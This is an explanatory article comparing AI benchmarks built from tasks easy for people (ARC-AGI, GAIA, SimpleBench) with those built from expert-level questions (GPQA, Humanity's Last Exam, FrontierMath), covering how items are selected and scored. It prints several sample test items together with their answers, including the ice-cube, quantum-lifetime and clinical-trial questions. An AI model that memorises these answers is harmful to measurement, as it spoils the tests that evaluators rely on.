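# Tests that are easy for people versus tests that stump experts: two rival ways to measure AI progress

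## What are the two kinds of test, and what do their designers disagree about?

Researchers track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) with two opposed kinds of test. One kind, which includes ARC-AGI, GAIA and SimpleBench, collects tasks that ordinary people can do but that AI systems failed when the test was new. The other kind collects questions that most people, often including specialists from neighbouring fields, cannot answer. Examples are GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath.

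One puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the original ARC-AGI test, shows the solver three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, one grid holds an incomplete symmetrical pattern and the other holds the finished pattern. The solver then gets another incomplete pattern and has to draw the finished version cell by cell, working out the rule from the examples alone. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced these puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and reported that a typical person can solve most of them without practice.

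*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question about hummingbird anatomy. Hummingbirds have a pair of small oval bones embedded in the tissue where a tail muscle attaches, and the solver must say how many paired tendons these bones support. A reader who has never studied bird anatomy has almost nothing to reason from, and the organisers accepted only questions that could not be answered with a quick internet search.

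### Five terms

Both collections are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because every team takes the same test and can repeat it cheaply.

The human baseline is the human result with which an AI score is compared, together with the rule for choosing the people tested and combining their results. That rule can determine whether an AI is judged better or worse than people. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) gives scores for MMLU, an older benchmark of over 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4, then a leading language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text), scored 86.4%. Non-specialists scored 34.5%, and the estimate for experts was 89.8%. GPT-4 was therefore far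 above people if the baseline was non-specialists, but slightly below them if it was experts.

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU became saturated once several models had passed 90%. According to *PotARCin* (2026), the original ARC set, now called ARC-AGI-1, is nearly saturated too.

The harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model sees, remembers and may use, and it can change a score a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with another harness, a "Provider Adapter".

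Designers also keep some test items, called the private set, from the public so that nobody can train a system on them. Chollet held back 200 of ARC's 1,000 tasks. Phan and colleagues published 2,500 questions and kept a further set hidden to detect models that had merely adapted to the public ones. Mialon and colleagues gave GAIA partial protection by publishing all 466 questions but withholding the answers to 300 of them.

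### Who can do the task, and how did the designers select it?

Both kinds of test are designed to be hard for machines, but they differ in how hard they are meant to be for people. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models could answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC tests, designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

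A human-easy test is a benchmark whose designers choose tasks because people can do them without special training but AI systems at the time cannot. An expert-level test is a benchmark whose designers choose questions because they need specialist training and defeat most people. A human-easy test is still human-easy after AI systems catch up. For example, AI systems have almost closed the gap with people on SimpleBench, though its questions are no harder for people than before. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions on space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, and a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. An early version of its page gave the model o1-preview 41.7%, and the later one gives Claude Fable 81.9%.

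Some benchmarks fit neither definition. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 594 problems from the Sunday Puzzle, a weekly word puzzle on the American public radio network NPR. In one, the solver must find a common foreign greeting whose letters can be rearranged into the capital of a neighbouring country ("ni hao" and Hanoi). An adult who grew up in the United States can understand the task and recognise the right answer on hearing it, but finding the answer is much harder. Perhaps 3 million people hear the programme each week and typically a few hundred send in a correct solution, though these figures don't give a solving rate because nobody knows how many listeners try. Still, the puzzles can remain unsolved after days of effort, and Wu and colleagues describe the set as challenging for both humans and models. The benchmark is not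 expert-level, because it requires only general knowledge. It is not human-easy either, because tasks in a human-easy test must be easy to do as well as to understand, and most people cannot be counted on to solve these puzzles.

School exams fall outside both definitions for a different reason. They take years of learning, but examiners write them for pupils who have followed an ordinary syllabus, which is not specialist training, and nobody picked the questions because machines failed them. Professional exams, such as those that license lawyers and doctors, are closer to expert-level tests because they do need specialist training. But they are meant to show that a candidate is fit to practise, and a well-prepared candidate should pass. They are better seen as forerunners of expert-level tests.

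Humanity's Last Exam also has borderline items. Phan and colleagues asked for graduate-level questions but also allowed highly specific ones, including trivia and local customs. A lifelong resident might answer a question about a local custom that a professor could not, because such knowledge is rare but requires no specialist training. The test still counts as expert-level because the definition depends on the rule its designers used to choose questions, and a few stray items do not change that rule.

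A task can also be long and still be easy for people. Mialon and colleagues wanted questions that were "conceptually simple although potentially tedious". One of GAIA's hardest examples starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The solver must identify the one who looks smaller, find his astronaut group, work out which member spent the least time in space (excluding those who never flew), and give that time in minutes. This takes time and care, but a person with a web browser can do every step without training. People took about 6 minutes on the simplest GAIA questions and 17 on the most complex, and answered 92% correctly overall.

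### Where the two designs came from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the observation behind human-easy tests in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level at draughts or intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. As an example, Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

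Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has shaped human senses and movement over a very long time, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent, so people overlook the work that seeing and walking involve. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied the point to how researchers talk about progress. When researchers at Google DeepMind described the board game Go as one of the most challenging domains, she asked, "Challenging for whom?" Go is hard for people, but charades, which people find easy, was then far beyond any machine.

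The paradox is poorly supported as a general law. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to make human and machine difficulty look inversely related. Erdil's milder claim, that human and machine difficulty are at best weakly correlated, needs less support.

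Narayanan's objection also limits what benchmarks can prove. Designers of human-easy tests choose tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, while designers of expert-level tests choose questions that are hard for most people and, at the time, for machines. Both leave out much of what machines already do well. A low score on either kind of test shows that a machine failed on those items, but it cannot show that tasks easy for people are hard for machines in general.

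Chollet argued for ARC without relying on the paradox. He was concerned that skill at a task is evidence of different things in people and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program need not have any such ability, because its developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and wanted a test in which neither people nor machines could draw on long preparation. ARC relies only on core knowledge, the basic notions people have without schooling, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and agents with goals. The puzzles are easy for people largely because Chollet left out everything that people have to study.

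Expert-level tests grew out of exams. MMLU covered academic and professional subjects, and by 2023 language models scored well above non-specialists on it. Mialon and colleagues cite reports that models could plausibly pass the US bar exam and had exceeded the passing score on the US medical licensing exam. Designers who wanted to keep measuring progress turned to questions at a higher educational level. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in physics, chemistry and biology wrote and vetted the problems in GPQA, whose name refers to "Google-proof" questions. Wu and colleagues observed that reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, appeared to be saturating GPQA within months. Humanity's Last Exam followed in 2025, with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors.

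### What the designers say

Phan and colleagues argued that measuring AI progress required harder questions. The best models scored above 90% on popular benchmarks, so those benchmarks could no longer show how capable the models were or how quickly they were improving. The researchers wanted a test on which models still had room to improve, and which would give scientists and policymakers a common reference point.

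In 2023, Mialon and colleagues responded to the same saturated exams with GAIA, a test whose questions are easy for people. They wrote that its philosophy "departs from the current trend in AI benchmarks", which was towards tasks "ever more difficult for humans". Their main evidence was that models were beating people on tasks that needed professional skills in law or chemistry, yet GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% of GAIA's questions, against 92% for people. In their view, general intelligence depends on being as robust as an average person on such questions, and another expert-level exam would not have exposed the models' weakness.

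They also asked who would grade solutions to mathematical problems that few people in the world can solve. This objection is stronger against open-ended work than against Humanity's Last Exam, which accepts only questions with a known answer that software can check. But an answer key does not show an outsider whether it is right, or where a model's reasoning went wrong. Wu and colleagues make this complaint about expert-level tests in general, because most people cannot follow the questions and have to take the results on trust.

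The ARC Prize Foundation stated the disagreement most sharply. Announcing ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's original set, ARC Prize (2025) said that all other AI benchmarks tested superhuman capabilities or specialised knowledge, which it called "PhD++" skills, and that only ARC-AGI made the opposite choice, using tasks that are easy for people. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that requiring tasks to be solvable by people stood "in opposition to" benchmarks of PhD++ problems.

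The claim to be the only one was overstated. GAIA had appeared sixteen months earlier with the stated aim of departing from that trend, and its questions don't require a doctorate. SimpleBench is another counter-example, with a baseline from people with unspecialised, high-school knowledge. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes the questions as relatively easy for humans and intended to challenge the models of the time. SimpleBench was probably public before the announcement, since the early version of its page features o1-preview, which is older than the OpenAI models in ARC Prize's results table. A narrower claim would have been fair, because GAIA and SimpleBench both depend on language and everyday knowledge, which ARC excludes.

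Designers also differ on trick questions. SimpleBench includes them on purpose, to test whether misleading wording throws a model off. Demosthenes Patramanis, an Oxford philosophy lecturer who wrote two questions for Humanity's Last Exam, took the opposite view in Wadham College's *Wadham lecturer's questions part of Humanity's Last Exam for AI* (2025): "The point was not to trick the AI by using weird phrasing". On this view, if a model fails only because the wording is obscure, the failure shows little about how well it can reason. The SimpleBench team could answer that people can handle the same wording, so handling it is part of ordinary competence.

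The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can. ARC Prize says AGI exists when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. The camps disagree mostly about whether it is more useful to measure how far machines fall short of the best-informed specialists or where they still fail at things almost anyone can do.

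## How is a test of tasks that are easy for people built and scored?

The designers of a test that is easy for people have to check that untrained people can do each task and that a machine cannot pass it by luck or memory. The ARC Prize Foundation's rules for ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in its series, are more elaborate than those for GAIA or SimpleBench. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short puzzle games, which the foundation calls environments. The player has to work out what each game is about, and the score depends on how far the player gets and in how few moves.

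### What the player sees

A practice game in ARC Prize's developer documentation illustrates the format. Coloured blocks appear on a grid, and each one vanishes when the player clicks it. The next level begins when all the blocks are gone. The first level has one block and the fifth has 64. The player isn't told the rules, but a person would probably click the block, see it vanish and guess that the aim is to clear the grid.

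The real environments are more complicated but use the same kind of display and controls, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Four of the five keys correspond roughly to up, down, left and right, while the fifth might rotate an object in one game and pick something up in another. The player can see which controls a game uses but has to find out what they do. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

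In its prompt, an AI model is told little more than that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. People received the same prompt, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Neither people nor models are told what counts as winning, and nothing in the prompt suggests that they should save moves.

Players need only core knowledge, which in ARC-AGI-3 includes simple physics, such as how things fall and bounce. Designers may not use letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The foundation names each environment with a four-character code, such as ls20, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

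Every environment has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, which both people and machines should find easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation also requires several different mechanics in each game and rejects games that only get larger from level to level. The practice game with the coloured blocks would fail this requirement because its five levels repeat one trick on bigger grids.

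### How an environment gets into the test

The foundation set up its own game studio. A developer wrote a description of a game for colleagues to review, then built a prototype and tried it out on the team. Members of the public played it only after that. People tested 414 candidate games, about three times as many as the final set contains.

One check is for novelty, since a player who has solved one game should not be able to reuse the solution in another. The foundation checks whether a single program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program but one 100-line program can solve both, the games are probably too similar.

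Another check looks for games that a player could win by pressing buttons at random. Software makes up to a million random moves in each environment and must not complete any level after the tutorial. It also maps the game, with a point for every position and an arrow for every possible move, to estimate how often a random player would win, which must be no more than once in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels are exempt from this limit. A random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, about 28 times the limit. The foundation accepts this because tutorials are meant to teach the controls, and its scoring rule gives that level the least weight.

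About ten members of the public then try each environment at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person gets one attempt, is prompted to finish after 20 minutes, and must stop at 30. The environment qualifies only if at least two of them, working independently, complete every level. If fewer do, the developer watches recordings of the attempts to see where people got stuck, and revises the environment.

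This is a selection filter, a rule that keeps or drops candidate items based on how people or AI systems did on them. It guarantees that each environment can be completed by someone without training, but it defines "easy" loosely, because a game that eight out of ten people fail can still qualify.

### Why most of the environments are secret

The foundation published only 25 of the 135 environments, as a demonstration. It uses a semi-private set of 55 to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so the foundation has to send the games there and accepts a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are fully private. The foundation uses them for its prize competition, and very few people have access to them.

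ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation reversed the balance because it believes that models had learned the style of the earlier puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful attempts, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received one of its puzzles as grids of plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the correct ARC colours. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles.

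For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones, and it never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves.

The foundation has given conflicting accounts of which set of games is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult for both people and AI. But in its current testing policy, which must be later because it discusses GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize treats the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Until the foundation explains the change, a gap between a model's public and semi-private scores is hard to interpret.

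### From moves to a score

The ARC-AGI-3 score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of moves an AI takes with the number people take. A move is any command that affects the game. A model's reasoning between moves doesn't lower its score, however long it is.

The foundation sets a separate human baseline for each level. It ranks only the people who completed the level, by number of moves, and takes the median. If there are two middle results, it uses the one with more moves. In an example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, four people finish a level and the third-best result becomes the baseline.

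If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the AI took, the level score is:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A level that the AI does not finish scores 0. For an environment with *n* levels, of which the AI completes the first *k*, the environment score is the smaller of two numbers:

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

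The second number is an average of the level scores in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. The first number is a ceiling. An AI that completes four levels out of five can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The total score is the plain average over all environments:

T = (sum of all environment scores) / (number of environments)

In an environment with five levels and a human baseline of 10 moves on each, an AI might finish levels 1 to 3 in 20 moves each and then get stuck.

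| Level | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10 | not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 1.50 |

The environment score is 1.50/15, or 10%, although the AI completed 60% of the levels. This is partly because the first three levels have only 6/15, or 40%, of the total weight. The AI also took twice as many moves as people, which would halve the score to 20% if it were proportional to efficiency. Because efficiency is squared, the score is halved again to 10%. The foundation's formula uses five levels, but its rules require at least six in every game. In a real environment with six levels, the same play would score 1.50/21, or about 7%.

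The foundation squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves because it thought half marks were too generous for an AI that needed twice as many moves as a person. With squaring, an AI that takes 12 moves where people take 10 gets 69% for the level, and one that takes 30 gets 11%. Early levels carry less weight because they are easy and an AI sometimes passes them by chance. Scoring each level separately prevents long levels from dominating the score. In the environment vc33, for example, the first level takes fewer than five moves and the sixth takes about 50.

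A low RHAE score can therefore mean different things. An AI scores 11% if it finishes every level of every game but always takes three times as many moves as people. It also scores 11% if it matches people in a ninth of the games and fails at level 1 in all the others.

### Where the 1.15 cap applies

The cap limits the reward for playing better than people, so an AI that finds a shortcut on one level cannot make up for poor play everywhere else. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the cap inconsistently. The formula caps the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of up to 132%. The text gives the maximum as 115%, which is correct only if the cap is applied after squaring.

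The foundation's other documents support the text, so the formula above follows them. On ARC Prize's scoring page, the ratio is squared first, and the level score is then capped at 1.15. The 14 April 2026 release notes for ARC Prize's software also list an increase in the cap on the level score from 100% to 115%. The order of squaring and capping made no difference while the cap was 100%, because 1 squared is 1, which may explain the error.

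Whether the cap comes before or after squaring now affects the score. If an AI earns the maximum on the first four of five levels, a cap after squaring lets it take about 19% more moves than people on the last level and still score 100% for the environment. A cap before squaring would let it take about 67% more. Either way, the foundation overstates what a perfect score means when it writes that the AI has matched the human baseline on every level, because levels finished in fewer moves can make up for one that took more.

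ARC Prize intended this leniency. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best person's result rather than the median, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize found that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach. It also found that players who easily beat the baseline on almost every level still scored below 100% because of one weak level. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

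### The cut-off

In official runs, the foundation stops an AI that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. Testing a leading model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the foundation considers the cutoff's effect on scores negligible because an AI that finished at the last moment would earn only (1/5)², or 4%, for the level. The foundation's own example of the formula, an AI that takes 100 moves against a baseline of 10 and scores 1%, could not occur in an official run, because the foundation would stop the AI after 50 moves.

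The argument is incomplete because levels come in a fixed order. An AI stopped on level 2 cannot attempt the later levels, which carry most of the weight. The effect is small only if an AI that struggles badly on one level would also have done badly on the rest. That is plausible, since later levels build on earlier ones, but the squaring does not guarantee it.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs each test once instead of averaging several attempts. Its policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000, but the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra's result with the standard harness cost $26,000.

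### What ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 did differently

The first two ARC tests use static puzzles like the one about symmetrical patterns. Each puzzle usually has two to five example pairs, and its grids have at most 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. The solver has all the information from the start and the aim is clear, so there is no need to explore. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. Efficiency does not affect it, although the foundation's leaderboard also shows the cost per puzzle.

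*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws in ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved only 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules. Nearly half the puzzles were therefore open to brute force, which is not the ability the test was meant to measure. The organisers also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little information about the puzzles.

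ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder to solve by search. Many combine several rules, or include symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In one, the grid contains coloured rectangles with holes in them, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of an outline determines which side.

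A puzzle passed the first round of human testing if at least two people each filled in at least one of its grids correctly within two attempts. This was looser than the ARC-AGI-3 rule, because about a third of the puzzles had more than one grid. Two further testers then completed every puzzle in the sets used for scoring. Chollet and colleagues also matched the public, semi-private and private sets so closely that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. A public score on ARC-AGI-2 should therefore predict a private one. This isn't true of ARC-AGI-3, because its private games were designed to be unfamiliar.

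People take longer to solve each new version of ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although Chollet and colleagues report only 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2. Successful attempts at ARC-AGI-3 environments took a median of 8.1 minutes. The puzzles still need no training, but one that counts as easy can now take several minutes of concentrated thought.

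### GAIA: simple steps, one short answer

GAIA lets the solver use the web, files and any other tools. Its questions were hard for AI systems in 2023 because a mistake at any step usually makes the final answer wrong. Mialon and colleagues sorted the 466 questions into three levels. The 146 at Level 1 generally need up to five steps and at most one tool. The 245 at Level 2 need about five to ten steps and several tools, and the 75 at Level 3 can need any number of steps and tools.

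The researchers wrote some questions themselves and paid annotators to write more. Each answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time, and not appear on the internet in plain text. To check the last requirement, the researchers typed the questions into a search engine. They found the answer on the first page of results for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and for none at the other levels.

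Most of the work went into removing ambiguity. For example, a question about a Wikipedia article may have two right answers if the article has changed and the question does not specify a date. Two new annotators independently answered each of 623 draft questions, and the researchers kept a question unchanged only if their answers confirmed the original one. About 68% of all questions passed, but only 47% of those at Level 3 did. The researchers repaired or dropped the rest. Writing and checking each question took annotators about two hours in total.

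One Level 1 question asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial of the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients from January to May 2018, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The annotator who wrote it found the site, searched it for "h pylori acne" and switched to the clinical trial results. The annotator then opened the matching trial, checked the dates, chose the table view and scrolled down to the actual enrolment, which was 90. This took eight steps and eight minutes. That is more steps than the definition of Level 1 usually allows, but Mialon and colleagues treat their definitions as guidelines.

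A program marks the answers by comparing them with the key, allowing for small differences in format. The prompt asks for numbers without units, so the correct response is "90". An AI that finds the right trial but copies the wrong figure gets no credit. The program does not check the steps, so a model that remembers a fact from its training can skip the search for it. GPT-4 answered some web questions this way without web access.

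GAIA questions can also become unanswerable over time, because they rely on live websites that can change or vanish. Mialon and colleagues expected this and suggested replacing broken questions every year. ARC-AGI-3 environments stay the same until the foundation edits them.

### SimpleBench: everyday sense against a tempting calculation

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and none of them requires tools. Most are short stories in which the obvious reasoning leads to a wrong answer. One of the ten *Try Yourself* sample questions describes a man alone in a bathroom who sees a light bulb fall towards the head of a bald man in the mirror. The solver has to notice that the bald man is the man's own reflection to decide whether the man should text him an apology.

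In another sample question, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second and some more at the start of the third, but none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying an egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute?

The correct answer is 0, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg melts ice. A person who pictures the scene needs no arithmetic. Arithmetic leads to two wrong answers, 20 and 11, since five cubes a minute for four minutes makes 20, and Beth must then have added 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 in the third minute. Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* lists both among the options, which are 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5. The correct answer depends on a judgement about what would probably happen in a kitchen, and the answer key's only explanation is that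 the cubes "likely melted". GAIA's designers tried to exclude that kind of judgement from their questions.

The standard prompt helps a little with this because it tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer". SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that a prompt written specially for the benchmark improved scores only slightly. That comparison doesn't show how much the word "realistic" was already helping.

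The check on how hard the questions are for people is much less thorough than in the other tests. The nine people who provided the human baseline answered only some of the questions, whereas at least two people had to solve each ARC-AGI-3 environment before it could be included.

A model answers every SimpleBench question five times, and its score is the average percentage correct. Random guessing would score about 17% on SimpleBench but almost nothing on GAIA or ARC. A weak model can score lower than random guessing on SimpleBench because the wrong options are tempting. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 10.7%.

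## How is a test of questions that stump specialists built and scored?

GPQA is a multiple-choice test like SimpleBench, but ruling out its wrong options takes a scientific education. Its answers are therefore harder to check than ARC's, where anyone can see whether a coloured pattern is symmetrical. If a biologist writes a question that nobody else answers correctly, the question may be very hard or its official answer may be wrong.

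### Six people for every GPQA question

Six people worked on each question in GPQA, a test built by David Rein and his colleagues. A specialist wrote the question, with four options and an explanation of the correct answer. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and sent comments, which the writer could use to revise it. A third specialist answered the revised version. Then three skilled people from other fields tried it, so a chemist might get a question about genetics. They could search the whole web but not consult AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. Writers earned bonuses when specialists answered correctly and outsiders did not, which gave them a reason to avoid both muddled and easy questions.

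Most published GPQA scores are for a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. A question qualified if both specialists who tested it chose the official answer and at least two of the three outsiders did not. The team also accepted some questions that a specialist had got wrong, if that person recognised the mistake after reading the question writer's explanation. Specialists' accuracy on Diamond is therefore below 100%, and the benchmark catalogue LabIndex gives it as 81.3%.

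The specialists' agreement is evidence that the official answer is right. If it were wrong and both specialists were guessing, they would both pick it only one time in 16. The outsiders' failure suggests that a web search is not enough to answer the question.

*GPQA*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to running the test, includes a sample question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must choose which energy difference would allow an observer to tell them apart clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts.

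A physicist knows that a short-lived state has no exact energy. Its energy is spread over a range of roughly

range = ħ / lifetime

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The range is therefore about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the other. The two energies must be further apart than that, and only 10⁻⁴ is large enough. The reasoning takes two divisions and a comparison. What makes the question hard is the knowledge it needs, because a person who has never met the rule would not know what to search for.

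### Humanity's Last Exam: machines first, then reviewers

GPQA admits questions based only on how people did on them, whereas Phan and colleagues used AI models as the first filter for Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors submitted questions online, and software tested each one on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all leading models at the time. Questions without images were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass with one correct response, since that might be a lucky guess.

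The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, resulting in about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set. About 41% of the public questions are in mathematics, 24% are multiple-choice and 14% include an image.

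The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them graded each question and suggested improvements. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers picked the best questions. But reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. Phan and colleagues told them that they did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

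After publication, the organisers also looked for questions that a web search could answer. They compared models with and without search tools, examined the questions that only the models with search got right, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Removing them barely changed models' scores.

Some questions require a lot of careful reasoning but little obscure knowledge. In one sample question, two counters stand on neighbouring points of a network. At each step, a coin toss selects one counter, which moves to a random neighbour of the other counter's point. The solver must choose the class of networks in which, after many steps, every possible arrangement of the counters is equally likely, wherever they started.

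Any move is exactly as likely as the move that reverses it, so no arrangement is favoured over another. The counters must also be able to get from every arrangement to every other. They can't if the network is in separate pieces, or if its points fall into two groups, say red and blue, with links only between red and blue. In the second case, a counter that starts on red always moves to a neighbour of the blue point where the other counter stands, so it stays on red. The right option is therefore the class of connected networks that can't be divided in this way. A good mathematics student could follow every step, but a solver who misses the red-and-blue case will choose a wrong option.

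### Scoring the answers and the confidence behind them

On GPQA, software compares the letter a model chose with the key. Answers to Humanity's Last Exam can take equivalent forms, such as a fraction and a decimal, so another language model, o3-mini, judges whether the response matches the key. o3-mini is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, so the tested model gets no credit for a correct answer if the key is wrong.

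The organisers also measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The model gives a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. If it is well calibrated, about half of the answers to which it assigns 50% confidence are correct. The software groups answers with similar confidence and calculates

calibration error = √( Σ (nᵢ / N) × (cᵢ − aᵢ)² )

where *N* is the total number of answers, *nᵢ* is the number in group *i*, *cᵢ* is their average stated confidence and *aᵢ* is the percentage that are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 10 right, then gives 100 with 50% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 80 and 20 points. The calibration error is √(½ × 80² + ½ × 20²), or about 58%. The plain average of the gaps would be 50%, so squaring penalises the model for its worst overconfidence.

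GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89%, meaning its stated confidence was typically about 90%. GPT-5, released after the test, got 25.3% right and had a calibration error of 50%.

The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o because it was one of the models used to filter the questions. Even a well-calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong, and the organisers deliberately collected questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The filtering also lowered its accuracy, and the organisers acknowledge that low scores are partly by design. They warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress, since models sometimes guess the right answer.

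### FrontierMath: the answer is a program

FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. Solving them requires both rare knowledge and long reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. The current version has 338 problems, of which only twelve are public.

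Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. The 43 problems in Tier 4 are research-level mathematics. Even an undergraduate problem can take a specialist hours, so the tiers indicate the background a solver needs more reliably than the time a problem takes.

The model submits its answer as a short computer program, which must produce the result within 30 seconds. The result is often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and each answer earns one point or none. Before submitting, the model can write and run other programs, for example to try a formula on small cases. It can use up to a million tokens, the fragments of words in which language models process text. At 660,000 tokens, the software makes it submit an answer so that it doesn't reach the limit without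 one.

Original problems can still have shortcuts. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The problem's writer may not have known about the preprint, and a reviewer probably couldn't rule out every such paper.

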